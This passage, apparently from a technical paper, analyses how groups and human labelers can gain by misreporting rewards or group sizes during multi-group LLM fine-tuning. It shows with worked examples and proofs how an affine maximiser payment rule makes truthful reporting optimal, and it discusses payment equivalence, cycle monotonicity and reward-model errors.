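The group's valuation is a ratio of two sums, each linear in the factors $e^{w_i \tilde r_i(x)/\lambda}$, so every local maximum is also a global maximum. The group can therefore follow the gradient until it reaches the limits on reports. With the maximum fixed at 1, its best report gives 1 to every response whose true reward exceeds the resulting valuation and 0 to every response whose true reward is lower.

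For group 1 in the running example, the gradient at the honest report is +0.279 for $a$, −0.066 for $b$ and −0.214 for $c$. The report for $a$ is already at its limit, so group 1 gains most by lowering the other two to zero. When it reports 1, 0, 0, the probabilities become 0.665, 0.134 and 0.200. Group 1's valuation rises from 0.704 to 0.786, and group 2's falls from 0.496 to 0.414.

The true objective falls from 1.853 to 1.750, which is below the initial model's score of 1.8. The weighted sum of valuations rises from 1.904 to 1.986 because the liar is the larger group. The fall in the objective comes entirely from the KL penalty, which grows from 0.051 to 0.236.

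The same reasoning settles what Theorem 4.3 leaves open for the KL penalty with a fixed maximum. Reporting rewards truthfully is a group's best option only if every response is worth 0, 1 or exactly the group's own valuation. A group whose rewards are all 0 or 1, such as one that values only lists of danger signs, always meets this condition. It cannot exaggerate because its true report is already as extreme as the rules allow. A group with intermediate rewards meets the condition only if those rewards all happen to equal its valuation, and a small change in another group's report would usually break that equality. Sun and colleagues call a nonzero $t$ highly likely but give no probability.

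A group that reports its rewards honestly never loses by overstating its size either, because the previous section showed that extra weight never lowers a group's own valuation. If the group also lies about its rewards, the derivative of its valuation with respect to its reported size changes from $\mathrm{Var}(r_i)/\lambda$ to $\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, \tilde r_i)/\lambda$, which cannot be negative as long as the false report never reverses the true order of two responses (ties are allowed). If group 1 falsely claims a third member, its valuation is 0.793, the same as if that member were real and slightly more than its best lie about rewards achieves. Combining the two lies raises its valuation to 0.900.

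### What a group has to know about the others

A group needs no information about the others to gain by inflating its size or understating its worst response. It does need such information to find the best way to misreport the responses in the middle, because the cut-off between those to overstate and those to understate is the group's own valuation, which depends on everyone's reports.

Suppose the clinic has six members instead of one and reports honestly. The trained model now favours the unhurried explanation, and group 1's valuation is only 0.291 if it reports honestly. Group 1 values the compromise $b$ at 0.6, so $b$ is now much better for it than what it usually gets.

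| Group 1's report for $a$, $b$, $c$ | Valuation, clinic of one | Valuation, clinic of six |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.6, 0.2 (the truth) | 0.704 | 0.291 |
| 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.742 | 0.324 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.786 | 0.274 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.700 | 0.383 |

Group 1 should understate how much it values the compromise when the clinic is small and overstate it when the clinic is large. If it misjudges the clinic's size, this misreport leaves it worse off than reporting truthfully. Understating $c$ alone is the safe choice, but it earns less than half of the best possible gain when the clinic is small and about a third when the clinic is large.

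With the chi-squared penalty, a group can find its best lie without this information. If $\lambda$ is large enough to keep all probabilities positive, the cut-off is the group's average reward under the initial model, which it can estimate by sampling from that model. In tests on Llama-2 models, Sun and colleagues found that groups gained both by inflating their size and by exaggerating their differences from the other group. The second lie requires some knowledge of the conflict.

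Other training rules may have no formula for the best lie. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, define a participant's regret as the most it could gain by changing its report. For group 1 against an honest clinic of one, the regret from lies about rewards is 0.082 per member, or 0.164 in all. Designers who train a mechanism from data have to estimate regret by searching for profitable lies. An and Du warn that a weak search underestimates regret, so a mechanism may appear truthful in training but fail when a participant searches harder for a profitable lie.

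### When every group exaggerates

In the original example with a clinic of one, suppose the clinic also lies. Its valuation is below 0.6, so it should report 0, 1, 1, rating the compromise as highly as its favourite. Group 1's best report is still 1, 0, 0.

| Who lies | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Valuation 1 | Valuation 2 | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.472 | 0.316 | 0.212 | 0.704 | 0.496 | 1.853 |
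| Group 1 | 0.665 | 0.134 | 0.200 | 0.786 | 0.414 | 1.750 |
| Group 2 | 0.361 | 0.441 | 0.198 | 0.665 | 0.535 | 1.816 |
| Both | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.746 | 0.454 | 1.822 |

Each group does better by lying whether or not the other lies. When both lie, neither can gain by changing its report again, so the bound on rewards stops the escalation that Archie and Veronica could not. The two lies partly cancel, which leaves the objective closer to its value under honest reporting than when group 1 lies alone. The larger group is still better off than if both had been honest, at the smaller group's expense.

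Inflated sizes have a different effect. If the public limit is ten members and both groups claim ten while reporting their rewards honestly, every response scores 12 and the model does not change. Both groups have a valuation of 0.6, so the larger group loses the influence its real size would have given it. If it alone went back to an honest count, its valuation would fall further.

Groups can also gain together by exaggerating. Suppose two groups have one member each, and both value the compromise at 0.7. If both are honest, each has a valuation of 0.638. If group 1 reports 1, 1, 0 and group 2 reports 0, 1, 1, the model produces the compromise more often and both valuations rise to 0.658. But the true objective falls from 1.271 to 1.192, because the exaggerated scores move the model further from its starting point, much as a smaller $\lambda$ would. When every group exaggerates, the penalty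 therefore protects less against errors in the reward models, even if no group's valuation falls.

Exaggerated reports still contain some information about a group's true preferences. Under the KL penalty with a fixed maximum, a group that is not indifferent always gives its true favourite the top reward, though it may give other responses the same reward. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) obtains a similar result for its own rule, which aims to give groups influence in proportion to their share of the population. Under that rule, each group does best by naming its true top choice whatever the others do, which limits how much groups can gain from strategic reporting in equilibrium.

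### Max-min training and a single dissenting labeler

Changing the objective does not by itself remove the incentive to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies individual labelers who compare responses and can label as if they had different preferences. Each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of a response's known features. Its counterexamples assume unlimited data and no KL penalty.

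The first proof concerns pessimistic social welfare, a method from Zhong and colleagues that allows for errors in the estimated rewards by assuming an unfavourable case. With unlimited data the errors vanish, and the method maximises the sum of the rewards. In the example, response $a$ has features (½, ½) and response $b$ has (¾, 0). Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and labeler 2 only about the second, with weights (0, 1). With honest labels, the total reward is 1 for $a$ and ¾ for $b$, so the model produces $a$, which is worth ½ to labeler 1. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature and labels according to (1, −1), the total for $a$ drops to ½, so the model switches to $b$, which is worth ¾ to labeler 1.

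Labeler 1 can also gain by misreporting under max-min training, with the same two responses, if labeler 2's weights are (½, ½). Under honest labels, $a$ gives both labelers ½, while $b$ gives labeler 2 only ⅜, so max-min selects $a$. When labeler 1 again labels according to (1, −1), $a$ appears to be worth nothing to labeler 1, so max-min favors labeler 1 as the person who seems worst off. Kleine Buening and colleagues have the model switch entirely to $b$. A model that can mix responses would score slightly higher on the max-min criterion by producing $b$ four times out of seven, which still raises labeler 1's true value from 0.5 to about 0.64.

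In the first example, the lie leaves labeler 2 with $b$, which is worth nothing to them, but total welfare falls only from 1 to ¾. Proposition 3.4 in the same work gives a case in which one liar among $k$ labelers destroys nearly all the welfare. The other $k-1$ labelers care only about a first feature, which response $a$ has in abundance. Labeler 1 cares only about a second feature. Response $b$ has a tiny amount, $\varepsilon$, of that feature and a lot of a third feature that nobody cares about. Labeler 1 claims to care about the third feature as strongly as the rules permit, which is just enough to make $b$ win. Labeler 1 gains $\varepsilon$, and the others lose everything they had. According to the published abstract, a single strategic labeler can cause "arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare".

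The construction depends on the other labelers having weak preferences. If $B$ is the greatest strength a labeler may report, each of them has a strength of $B/(k-1)$, so one labeler reporting $B$ can match all of them combined. The proof also sums the labelers' utilities, although the paper defines welfare as their average. With the average, the absolute loss shrinks as $k$ grows, but the fraction of welfare lost stays close to 100 per cent.

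Sun and colleagues' standard form for rewards limits this kind of damage. A group's reported total for any model lies between 0 and its reported size, so the provider never gives up more than that size in the rest of the objective to please the group. If the reported size is true and the group gains from its lie, the true objective falls by at most $w_i$. In the running example, this limit is 2 for group 1, and the actual loss was about 0.1. A small group can therefore do only limited harm by lying about its rewards, but inflating its reported size raises the limit.

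### Strategic labels in ordinary pooled training

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that pooled training rewards dishonesty, even though it seems to leave less room for exaggeration because a label records only which response someone prefers. They prove that the Borda ranking described in the previous section arises whenever the labels depend on something missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. Voting theorists have long known that people can gain by misreporting under the Borda count, so annotators have the same incentive.

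Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three responses $x$, $y$, $z$ from best to worst, and the other 40 per cent rank them $y$, $x$, $z$. If everyone is honest, $x$ beats $y$ in 60 per cent of comparisons and always beats $z$, so its average win rate is 80 per cent. The average for $y$ is 70 per cent. If the minority falsely labels $z$ as better than $x$, the average for $x$ falls to 60 per cent while that for $y$ stays at 70, so the fitted reward model ranks $y$ first, as the minority prefers.

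Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe who might be tempted to misreport. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from customers who mostly have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The students who need this information care about it far more than the others mind seeing it, but each honest label counts the same. False labels on other comparisons are one of the few ways these students could make their preference count for more. The argument rests on voting theory, and the experiments do not involve strategic annotators.

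A more recent result instead gives conditions under which honesty is optimal. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider a system that chooses between two options at a time and faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. People's utilities are again weighted sums of known features. They prove that pooled training then affects everyone's welfare exactly as if the system answered each question by picking a labeler at random and following that person's label. If people label without noise, honesty is optimal, because a false label on $x$ against $z$ can only make the system choose the option that the labeler likes less when it faces that question.

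The two results differ in what the trained model has to do. In the Borda example, the model produces the response with the highest reward, so it never has to choose between $x$ and $z$, and the false labels do not hurt the minority. A chatbot that writes its own answers and trains with a small $\lambda$ is closer to that case. Noise also gives people a reason to exaggerate again in the setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues. Someone whose honest labels favour the preferred option 73 per cent of the time would do better by always choosing it.

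## A payment rule that makes truthful reporting optimal

The pivot payment stopped Ben from exaggerating about the street lamp. Sun and colleagues point out that the textbook version does not carry over directly to fine-tuning, because the training objective includes a penalty that does not belong to any group.

### Why the charge must include the penalty

Suppose the provider charged each group only for what the other groups lose because it takes part. Without the emergency department (group 1), the provider would train on the clinic's rewards alone, and the clinic's valuation would be 0.704. When group 1 takes part and reports honestly, the clinic's valuation is 0.496, so group 1 pays the difference, 0.208. Group 1's two members gain 1.408 from the model, which leaves the group with 1.200 after the payment.

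Now suppose group 1 reports 1, 0, 0, the lie about rewards that benefits it most when there are no payments. The clinic's valuation falls to 0.414 and the charge rises to 0.290. But group 1's gain rises to 1.572, so it keeps 1.282 after the charge, still more than it would keep by reporting truthfully.

Under this charge, group 1's utility is the weighted sum of both groups' valuations, minus a constant. The provider maximises the weighted sum minus the KL penalty. Group 1 therefore wants the model to move further from the initial model than the provider does, and it can achieve this by exaggerating. Its lie raises the penalty from 0.051 to 0.236, and the charge does not cover the increase.

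The remedy is to charge for the penalty as well. The survey *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) interprets a closely related case, in which the objective rewards randomness, by adding an imaginary player who cares only about that term. The usual pivot payment is then applied to the enlarged game. In fine-tuning, the imaginary player wants the model to stay close to the initial one. This player adds no new opportunity to lie, because the provider chose the penalty and therefore knows the player's preferences.

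### The affine maximiser payment

Write $D(\pi)$ for the penalty, which may be KL or any other in Sun and colleagues' family. Leaving out group $i$'s own term, the rest of the objective is

$$R_{-i}(\pi) = \sum_{j \ne i} w_j v_j(\pi) - D(\pi),$$

where the sizes and valuations are those that the other groups report. Let $\pi_{-i}$ be the model that maximises this expression, which is the model the provider would train if group $i$ did not exist. Let $\hat\pi$ be the model it actually trains. The affine maximiser payment charges group $i$

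$$p_i = R_{-i}(\pi_{-i}) - R_{-i}(\hat\pi).$$

For group 1, the rest of the objective is the clinic's valuation minus the KL penalty:

| Model | Clinic's valuation | KL penalty | Rest of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without group 1 | 0.7039 | 0.0513 | 0.6526 |
| Group 1 reports honestly | 0.4961 | 0.0513 | 0.4448 |
| Group 1 reports 1, 0, 0 | 0.4140 | 0.2357 | 0.1783 |

An honest group 1 pays 0.208 and keeps 1.200, as before. The two charges agree here only because the models in the first two rows are mirror images and equally far from the initial model. If group 1 lies, it pays 0.474 and keeps 1.098, so it now loses 0.102 by lying. The clinic also pays when both groups are honest. Without the clinic, the rest of the objective would reach 1.403, compared with 1.357 at the trained model. The clinic therefore pays the difference, 0.046, out of its gain of 0.496 and keeps 0.450.

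A group's report affects its charge only by changing the trained model. Nisan shows why this matters with a single-item auction. If the item is free, every bidder exaggerates its value. If the winner pays his own bid, an honest winner gains nothing, so bidders understate. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, his own bid affects whether he wins but not what he pays, so honesty is optimal.

Payments of this kind for a KL-penalised objective predate RLHF. Huang and Kannan (2012), in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, studied a mechanism that picks each outcome with probability proportional to its prior probability times an exponential of its total value. The trained model has the same formula, with the initial model in place of the prior. Huang and Kannan proved that the mechanism's distribution maximises expected total value minus a KL penalty, and that suitable payments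 make truthful reporting optimal.

Huang and Kannan wanted to protect privacy. Oil companies bidding for fields, for example, may not want the outcome to reveal what they know about each field. Applied to fine-tuning, their result means that a group with one member cannot change the probability of any response by more than a factor of $e^{2/\lambda}$, whatever it reports. That factor is about 7.4 at $\lambda = 1$ and 1.2 at $\lambda = 10$. A larger penalty makes it harder to infer a group's preferences from the model's answers, but Huang and Kannan warn that the charges can also reveal those preferences unless the organiser adds noise.

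### Proof for rewards and sizes together

Take any reports by the other groups, whether true or false, and let group $i$ report whatever it likes. If $w_i$ and $v_i$ stand for its true size and true valuation, its utility is

$$u_i = w_i v_i(\hat\pi) - p_i = \big[\,w_i v_i(\hat\pi) + R_{-i}(\hat\pi)\,\big] - R_{-i}(\pi_{-i}).$$

The last term does not depend on group $i$'s report. The expression in square brackets is the objective that the provider maximises when group $i$ reports truthfully, so a truthful report leads the provider to choose a model that maximises this expression. Any other report leads to a model from the same set, which cannot give a higher value. The mechanism is therefore DSIC.

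The same proof covers lies about rewards and lies about size, since both affect the group only through $\hat\pi$. Its only assumptions about the penalty are that group $i$'s report does not change it and that a best model exists.

Charges are never negative, because $\pi_{-i}$ is by definition the model at which $R_{-i}$ is highest. This holds for dishonest groups too.

Individual rationality follows from comparing the trained model with $\pi_{-i}$. When group $i$ is honest, the bracket is at least as large at $\hat\pi$ as at $\pi_{-i}$, so

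$$u_i \;\ge\; w_i v_i(\pi_{-i}) + R_{-i}(\pi_{-i}) - R_{-i}(\pi_{-i}) \;=\; w_i v_i(\pi_{-i}) \;\ge\; 0.$$

An honest group therefore does at least as well as if it had stayed silent and used the others' model for free. Group 1 keeps 1.200, compared with 0.992 if it had stayed silent, and the clinic keeps 0.450, compared with 0.407.

Only the final inequality requires non-negative rewards. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, show what can happen without them, using the example of a seller who owns a good worth 3 to her and 5 to a buyer. The pivot rule transfers the good and makes the buyer pay 3, but the money goes to the organiser, so the seller loses her good and receives nothing. If the buyer values the good at only 2, the seller keeps it but has to pay 2.

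Individual rationality also guarantees only that a group's utility is at least zero, so a group can still end up worse off than if it had kept the initial model. The clinic's valuation under that model was 0.6, and fine-tuning lowers it even before the charge. Group 1 started with a total gain of 1.2 and ends with 1.200. Training raises the weighted sum of valuations by 0.104, but the charges come to 0.254, so the two groups together would have preferred no fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues do expect the groups to share the cost of training, and the charges would cover part of it.

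### What an honest group keeps under the KL penalty

Recall that with a KL penalty, the value of the objective at any model $\pi$ is $\lambda \log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal model. The same identity holds for the rest of the objective, with $\pi_{-i}$ as the optimum and $Z_{-i}$ as the normaliser computed from the other groups' scores alone. Substituting both into the utility and the charge gives

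$$u_i = \lambda \log Z - \lambda \log Z_{-i} - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad p_i = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_{-i}).$$

Here $Z$ and $\pi^*$ use group $i$'s true rewards and size. Ng and colleagues derive the first formula for the case with an entropy term, which corresponds to an initial model that gives every response the same probability.

When group $i$ is honest, $\hat\pi = \pi^*$ and the last term of its utility disappears. It keeps

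$$u_i = \lambda\,(\log Z - \log Z_{-i}),$$

the amount by which its presence raises the best achievable objective. Economists call this its marginal contribution. In the example, $\lambda \log Z$ is 1.853 with both groups, 0.653 without group 1 and 1.403 without the clinic. The differences are the 1.200 and 0.450 found above.

The charge measures how far the group has moved the model from what the other groups would have chosen without it. A group that rates all responses equally does not move the model, so it pays nothing, however many members it reports. The clinic pays less than group 1 because its single member moves the model less.

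If a group lies, its loss is $\lambda$ times the divergence between the model it obtains and the model that honesty would have produced. This equals the fall in the true objective. After group 1 reports 1, 0, 0, the objective is 1.750 instead of 1.853, and the drop of 0.102 (before rounding) is exactly what group 1 loses. Other lies follow the same pattern:

| Group 1's report | Total gain | Charge | Utility | Fall in true objective |
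|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1.408 | 0.208 | 1.200 | 0 |
| Rewards 1, 0.6, 0 | 1.484 | 0.295 | 1.189 | 0.011 |
| A third member | 1.587 | 0.430 | 1.157 | 0.043 |
| Rewards 1, 0, 0 | 1.572 | 0.474 | 1.098 | 0.102 |
| Rewards 1, 0, 0 and a third member | 1.800 | 0.913 | 0.887 | 0.313 |

Every lie in the table improves the model for group 1 but raises the group's payment by more than the improvement is worth. However, the penalty for a small lie is small. Understating only the least-liked response lowers group 1's utility by about 1 per cent, so a group that finds it troublesome to report its rewards precisely has little financial reason to make the effort.

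The derivative of $\lambda \log Z$ with respect to a group's weight is the group's valuation, so an honest group's utility, which equals its marginal contribution, is the integral of its valuation as its weight grows from 0 to its true size. Group 1's valuation rises from 0.496 at weight 0, through 0.6 at weight 1, to 0.704 at weight 2. The average is 0.6, which gives a utility of $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$. The group pays the difference between its final valuation of 0.704 and this average, or 0.104 per member.

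The symmetry of the example keeps this average at 0.6 for every $\lambda$. A weaker penalty gives group 1 a better model, but the charge offsets the whole improvement. Group 1 pays 0.021 at $\lambda = 10$ and 0.681 at $\lambda = 0.2$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the charge approaches the textbook pivot payment of 0.8. In that limit the model always produces $a$, worth 0.2 to the clinic, whereas without group 1 it would have produced $c$, worth 1. Huang and Kannan likewise describe VCG as the limiting case of their mechanism.

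### Weights chosen by the provider

If the provider also applies a policy multiplier $a_i$ to group $i$'s term, one that the group cannot influence, the objective becomes

$$\sum_j a_j w_j v_j(\pi) - D(\pi),$$

and $R_{-i}$ now includes the other groups' multipliers. Nath, in *CS 6001*, a set of lecture slides, gives the general form of such a rule. An affine maximiser picks the outcome with the highest weighted sum of valuations plus a fixed bonus for each outcome, which in fine-tuning is minus the penalty. To make it truthful, the provider must divide the charge by the group's own multiplier:

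$$p_i = \frac{1}{a_i}\big[\,R_{-i}(\pi_{-i}) - R_{-i}(\hat\pi)\,\big].$$

The proof needs only one change. Group $i$'s utility is now

$$u_i = \frac{1}{a_i}\Big[\,a_i w_i v_i(\hat\pi) + R_{-i}(\hat\pi) - R_{-i}(\pi_{-i})\,\Big].$$

The first two terms in the bracket form the provider's new objective, and, as before, the group cannot affect the third. Since $a_i$ is positive, dividing by it does not change which model is best for the group, so truthful reporting remains optimal.

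A provider that forgets to divide leaves the group with a utility of $w_i v_i(\hat\pi) + R_{-i}(\hat\pi)$, minus a constant. This is the objective with the group's multiplier reset to 1, so the group will try to undo the policy. Suppose the provider counts the emergency department double. Group 1 has two members, and it considers claiming only one:

| Reported members | Total gain | Undivided charge | Utility | Divided charge | Utility |
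|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the truth) | 1.723 | 0.666 | 1.057 | 0.333 | 1.390 |
| 1 | 1.408 | 0.208 | 1.200 | 0.104 | 1.304 |

Group 1 gains by hiding a member under the undivided charge, because this exactly cancels the doubling, but it does better by telling the truth under the correct charge. If the provider instead counts the department at half weight, the undivided charge is too low rather than too high, and group 1 can raise its utility from 1.147 to 1.200 by claiming four members.

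The favoured department has two members and pays about 0.17 per member. An ordinary department with four members would pay the same amount per member for the same model, or 0.666 in total. The division therefore doesn't give a second advantage to a group that already has extra influence.

If the multiplier is zero, Nath sets the charge to zero and requires that the group's report not break ties between equally good outcomes. With a KL penalty the best model is unique, so ties cannot occur. The provider must also set the multipliers without using the group's own report. If it divides the rewards by the total reported size to average them, each group can change everyone's multiplier by claiming more members, and the proof no longer applies.

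Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that if there are finitely many outcomes, at least three, and the rule can select every one of them, then payments can make honesty a dominant strategy for participants with unrestricted valuations only if the rule is an affine maximiser. The lecture notes *Mechanisms with Payments* accordingly describe truthful mechanisms in this setting as simple variations of VCG. Roberts's theorem does not by itself rule out truthful payments for other training rules, because the reporting game restricts valuations to expected values of non-negative, normalised rewards.

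### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that a unit of reward is worth one unit of money to every member. Suppose it is worth two units to each member of group 1. The group's utility, measured in money, is then 2.608 if it reports truthfully and 2.779 if it claims four members. The charge is too low relative to the group's gain, as it was when the provider halved group 1's weight without adjusting the charge. A provider that knew the exchange rate could double the charge to make truthful reporting optimal again. But the rate is private, and a report in the standard form, which fixes the largest reward at 1, cannot include it.

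The proof also assumes that each group cares only about its own valuation and charge. Hospitals in one city may well care about each other's patients, or compete for them. If group 1 valued the clinic's gain half as much as an equal gain of its own, its best report would be 1, 0.7, 0.4, which is milder than the truth. If it counted the clinic's gain as a loss at the same rate, it would exaggerate and report 1, 0.5, 0. The proof considers only one group's lie at a time, so it does not cover groups that coordinate their reports.

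Both the valuation and the utility are averages over the model's random answers. Huang and Kannan state the corresponding assumption that participants are risk-neutral, meaning they care about the expected result and not about how much it varies. This assumption is fairly safe for a group that will ask the model thousands of questions, but less safe for an emergency department that fears a single disastrous answer more than the average reward reflects.

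Finally, the provider must find the best model in a fixed set that the group's report does not affect. The proof does not require this set to include all possible distributions. Suppose that training at $\lambda = 1$ always stops early and ends at the model that would be optimal for $\lambda = 2$. If group 1 claims a third member, the extra weight makes up for the early stop, and the provider arrives at the true optimum. The lie raises group 1's utility and the true objective by 0.013 each. Under this payment rule, a single group can profit from a lie only if the lie improves the objective calculated with that group's true preferences and the others' reports.

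## Uniqueness, errors, computing cost and other limits of the payment rule

The affine maximiser payment charges the clinic for a model that serves it worse than the initial model, and requires the provider to work out what it would have trained without each group. Despite these drawbacks, a provider using the welfare-maximising rule has very little room to find a charge that is lower or easier to compute and still makes honesty optimal.

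### Payment equivalence

Fix what the other groups report, and compare two groups that might sit in position $i$. One has size $w$ and rewards $r$, leads to the model $\pi$ and pays $p$. The other has $w'$ and $r'$, leads to $\pi'$ and pays $p'$. Under a truthful rule, neither gains by posing as the other, which puts bounds on the difference between their charges:

$$w\sum_x \big(\pi'(x)-\pi(x)\big)\,r(x) \;\le\; p'-p \;\le\; w'\sum_x \big(\pi'(x)-\pi(x)\big)\,r'(x).$$

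In the running example, the bounds require the emergency department (group 1) to pay between 0 and 0.416 more than an imaginary two-member group that gives all three responses a reward of 1. Applying the bounds twice, through a halfway report of 1, 0.8, 0.6, narrows the range to between 0.104 and 0.312. With ever smaller steps, the range shrinks to 0.208. This equals group 1's affine maximiser payment, because the indifferent group pays nothing under that rule.

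Any two truthful payment rules for the same training rule charge a group amounts that differ only by a term the group cannot influence, because that term depends only on the other groups' reports and the initial model. Economists call this payment equivalence, or revenue equivalence.

When everyone knows the group sizes, Sun and colleagues derive payment equivalence from a theorem in Nisan's chapter, which requires the possible preferences to form a connected set. The chapter's proof covers finitely many outcomes, but a model's probabilities vary continuously. *Characterization of Revenue Equivalence* (Heydenreich, Müller and colleagues, 2007) cites an example by Holmström in which equivalence fails for a continuum of outcomes. The conclusion still holds for fine-tuning because a group's valuation is linear in its rewards. An honest group's utility is therefore the maximum of a family of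 linear functions of those rewards, and the training rule determines the utility's slope almost everywhere.

Whole-number sizes cause a different problem, because a group's size cannot vary continuously between two and three. Suppose everyone knows group 1's rewards and only its size is private. The provider could offer the group a discount of 0.03 for reporting three members. Under the ordinary charge, a group of two would lose 0.043 by claiming three, and a group of four would lose 0.036. Both losses exceed the discount, so honesty remains optimal, yet the new charges are not the old ones plus a constant.

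The discount stops working once rewards are private too. A two-member group that likes all responses equally does not care which model it gets, so it would claim a third member to collect the 0.03 discount. An indifferent group must therefore pay the same whatever size it reports. Small changes in rewards connect the indifferent report to every other report of the same size, so reports of different sizes are connected through indifferent reports.

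Sun and colleagues use this connection in Theorem 4.9 to prove payment equivalence for continuous training rules, meaning that similar combined scores lead to similar models. The KL and chi-squared penalties both give continuous rules. If no response's score changes by more than $\delta$, the KL rule changes each probability by at most a factor of $e^{2\delta/\lambda}$, and the chi-squared rule changes it by at most $\delta/\lambda$. The total variation penalty can produce jumps. For example, with two equally likely responses, the probability of one falls to zero as soon as the score gap passes $2\lambda$.

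### How much a provider can add

The only freedom in choosing the payment is a term outside the group's control, and Theorem 4.11 bounds that term from above and below. If no group ever receives money, the term cannot be negative, because an indifferent group pays zero under the affine maximiser payment and would receive money if its charge were any lower. The affine maximiser payment is therefore the lowest truthful charge under which no group receives money.

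Individual rationality limits the extra charge to the smallest utility that any possible group could have in that position. Sun and colleagues construct a case with two responses in which the initial model produces the first with probability $\epsilon$. One group likes only the first response, and every other group likes only the second. Training cannot raise the first response's probability, so the first group's utility is at most $\epsilon$, and so is any extra charge.

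The running example allows a larger extra charge. With the clinic's report fixed, the group with the lowest utility would be a single member who likes only response $a$, which the clinic's own model produces 21 per cent of the time. That member's utility would be 0.311, so the provider could add a flat 0.311 to group 1's charge. The same calculation allows an extra 0.191 for the clinic. Total charges would rise from 0.254 to 0.755, and neither group would have a reason to lie or stay away. A real language model has far more possible responses, nearly all of them very rare, so a group that likes only one rare response would get almost no utility from the model. The permissible extra charge is therefore close to zero.

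The lecture notes *Uniqueness of the VCG Mechanism* prove the textbook version of this result, in which the pivot rule is the only payment rule that satisfies individual rationality and never pays people for taking part. *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (2010) removes the remaining freedom in choosing payments by requiring that someone who values every outcome at zero pay nothing. The standard form for rewards excludes an all-zero report, so the indifferent group takes its place.

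### Training rules that no charge can make truthful

Payments can also fail entirely if the training rule is unsuitable. The general test is cycle monotonicity, which the economist Jean-Charles Rochet introduced in 1987. For two possible reports $s$ and $t$, let $\ell(s,t)$ be what a group whose true report is $t$ gains in valuation by reporting $t$ instead of $s$:

$$\ell(s,t) = w_t\,\big[\,v_t(\pi_t) - v_t(\pi_s)\,\big].$$

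A payment rule can make the training rule truthful if and only if these gains add up to at least zero around every cycle of reports. The condition is necessary because truthfulness requires $\ell(s,t) \ge p_t - p_s$, and the charges cancel when these inequalities are added around a cycle. It is sufficient because shortest distances between reports then exist, with $\ell(s,t)$ as the length of the step from $s$ to $t$, and the provider can charge each report its shortest distance from a fixed starting report. Heydenreich and colleagues use similar distances between outcomes to show that payments are unique up to a constant exactly when, for every pair of outcomes, the shortest distances in the two directions add up to zero.

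Checking every cycle of reports takes a lot of work, but checking only cycles of two reports is sometimes enough. *Convex Choice* (2024) cites a theorem that it is enough when the rule has finitely many outcomes, valuations are linear in the private information, and the set of possible preferences is convex. This would cover a provider that picks from a short list of trained models when group sizes are public and each group's rewards sum to 1.

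Sun and colleagues do not apply the test to max-min or Nash welfare, but a cycle of two reports shows that both can fail it. Suppose each group is known to have one member and there is no KL penalty. The clinic gives responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The emergency department is either strict, with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, or easygoing, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0.2. Under either kind of welfare, the best model never produces $a$, whether the department is strict or easygoing.

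| | Max-min | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of $b$, strict report | 0.909 | 1 |
| Probability of $b$, easygoing report | 0.615 | 0.875 |
| Strict department's gain from honesty | 0.176 | 0.075 |
| Easygoing department's gain from honesty | −0.235 | −0.100 |
| Sum around the cycle | −0.059 | −0.025 |

Under both objectives, the easygoing department counts as already well served, so the clinic gets more of its favourite. Under max-min, the easygoing department gains 0.235 by pretending to be strict. To deter it, the provider would have to charge at least 0.235 more for the strict report. But a truly strict department would then pretend to be easygoing, which lowers its valuation by only 0.176, so no pair of charges deters both lies. A sufficiently weak KL penalty barely changes these models, so the sums stay negative.

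Results from other settings are mixed. Nisan notes that payments can make max-min truthful when each person's private information is a single number, such as the value of winning. But *Setting Lower Bounds on Truthfulness* (2015) proves that, in more general problems, truthful mechanisms cannot even approximate max-min fairness "within *any ratio*". *Understanding Incentives* (2013) constructs optimal mechanisms for a version of max-min that allows random allocations, but with only the weaker Bayesian guarantee that honesty is best on average for participants who know the distribution of the others' preferences.

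### Errors in the reward models

The proof of truthfulness assumes that the provider trains on exactly the rewards a group reports, but in practice the provider uses estimates. By Theorem 4.12, if these estimates differ from the reported rewards by at most $\epsilon$ for every response, a group can gain at most $2w_i\epsilon$ by misreporting under the affine maximiser payment.

To see why, write $A(\pi)$ for the objective calculated with group $i$'s true rewards and $\hat A(\pi)$ for the version with errors. Apart from a constant, the group's utility is $A$ at the trained model. An error of $\epsilon$ per response shifts each member's valuation by at most $\epsilon$, so $A$ and $\hat A$ never differ by more than $w_i\epsilon$. An honest report leads the provider to the model $\hat\pi$ that maximises $\hat A$. For any other model $\pi$,

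$$A(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat A(\hat\pi) - w_i\epsilon \;\ge\; \hat A(\pi) - w_i\epsilon \;\ge\; A(\pi) - 2w_i\epsilon.$$

Group $i$ can gain at most $2w_i\epsilon$ by lying. Errors in the other groups' rewards do not raise this bound if the provider uses the same numbers for training and for charging, because the argument holds whatever the other groups report.

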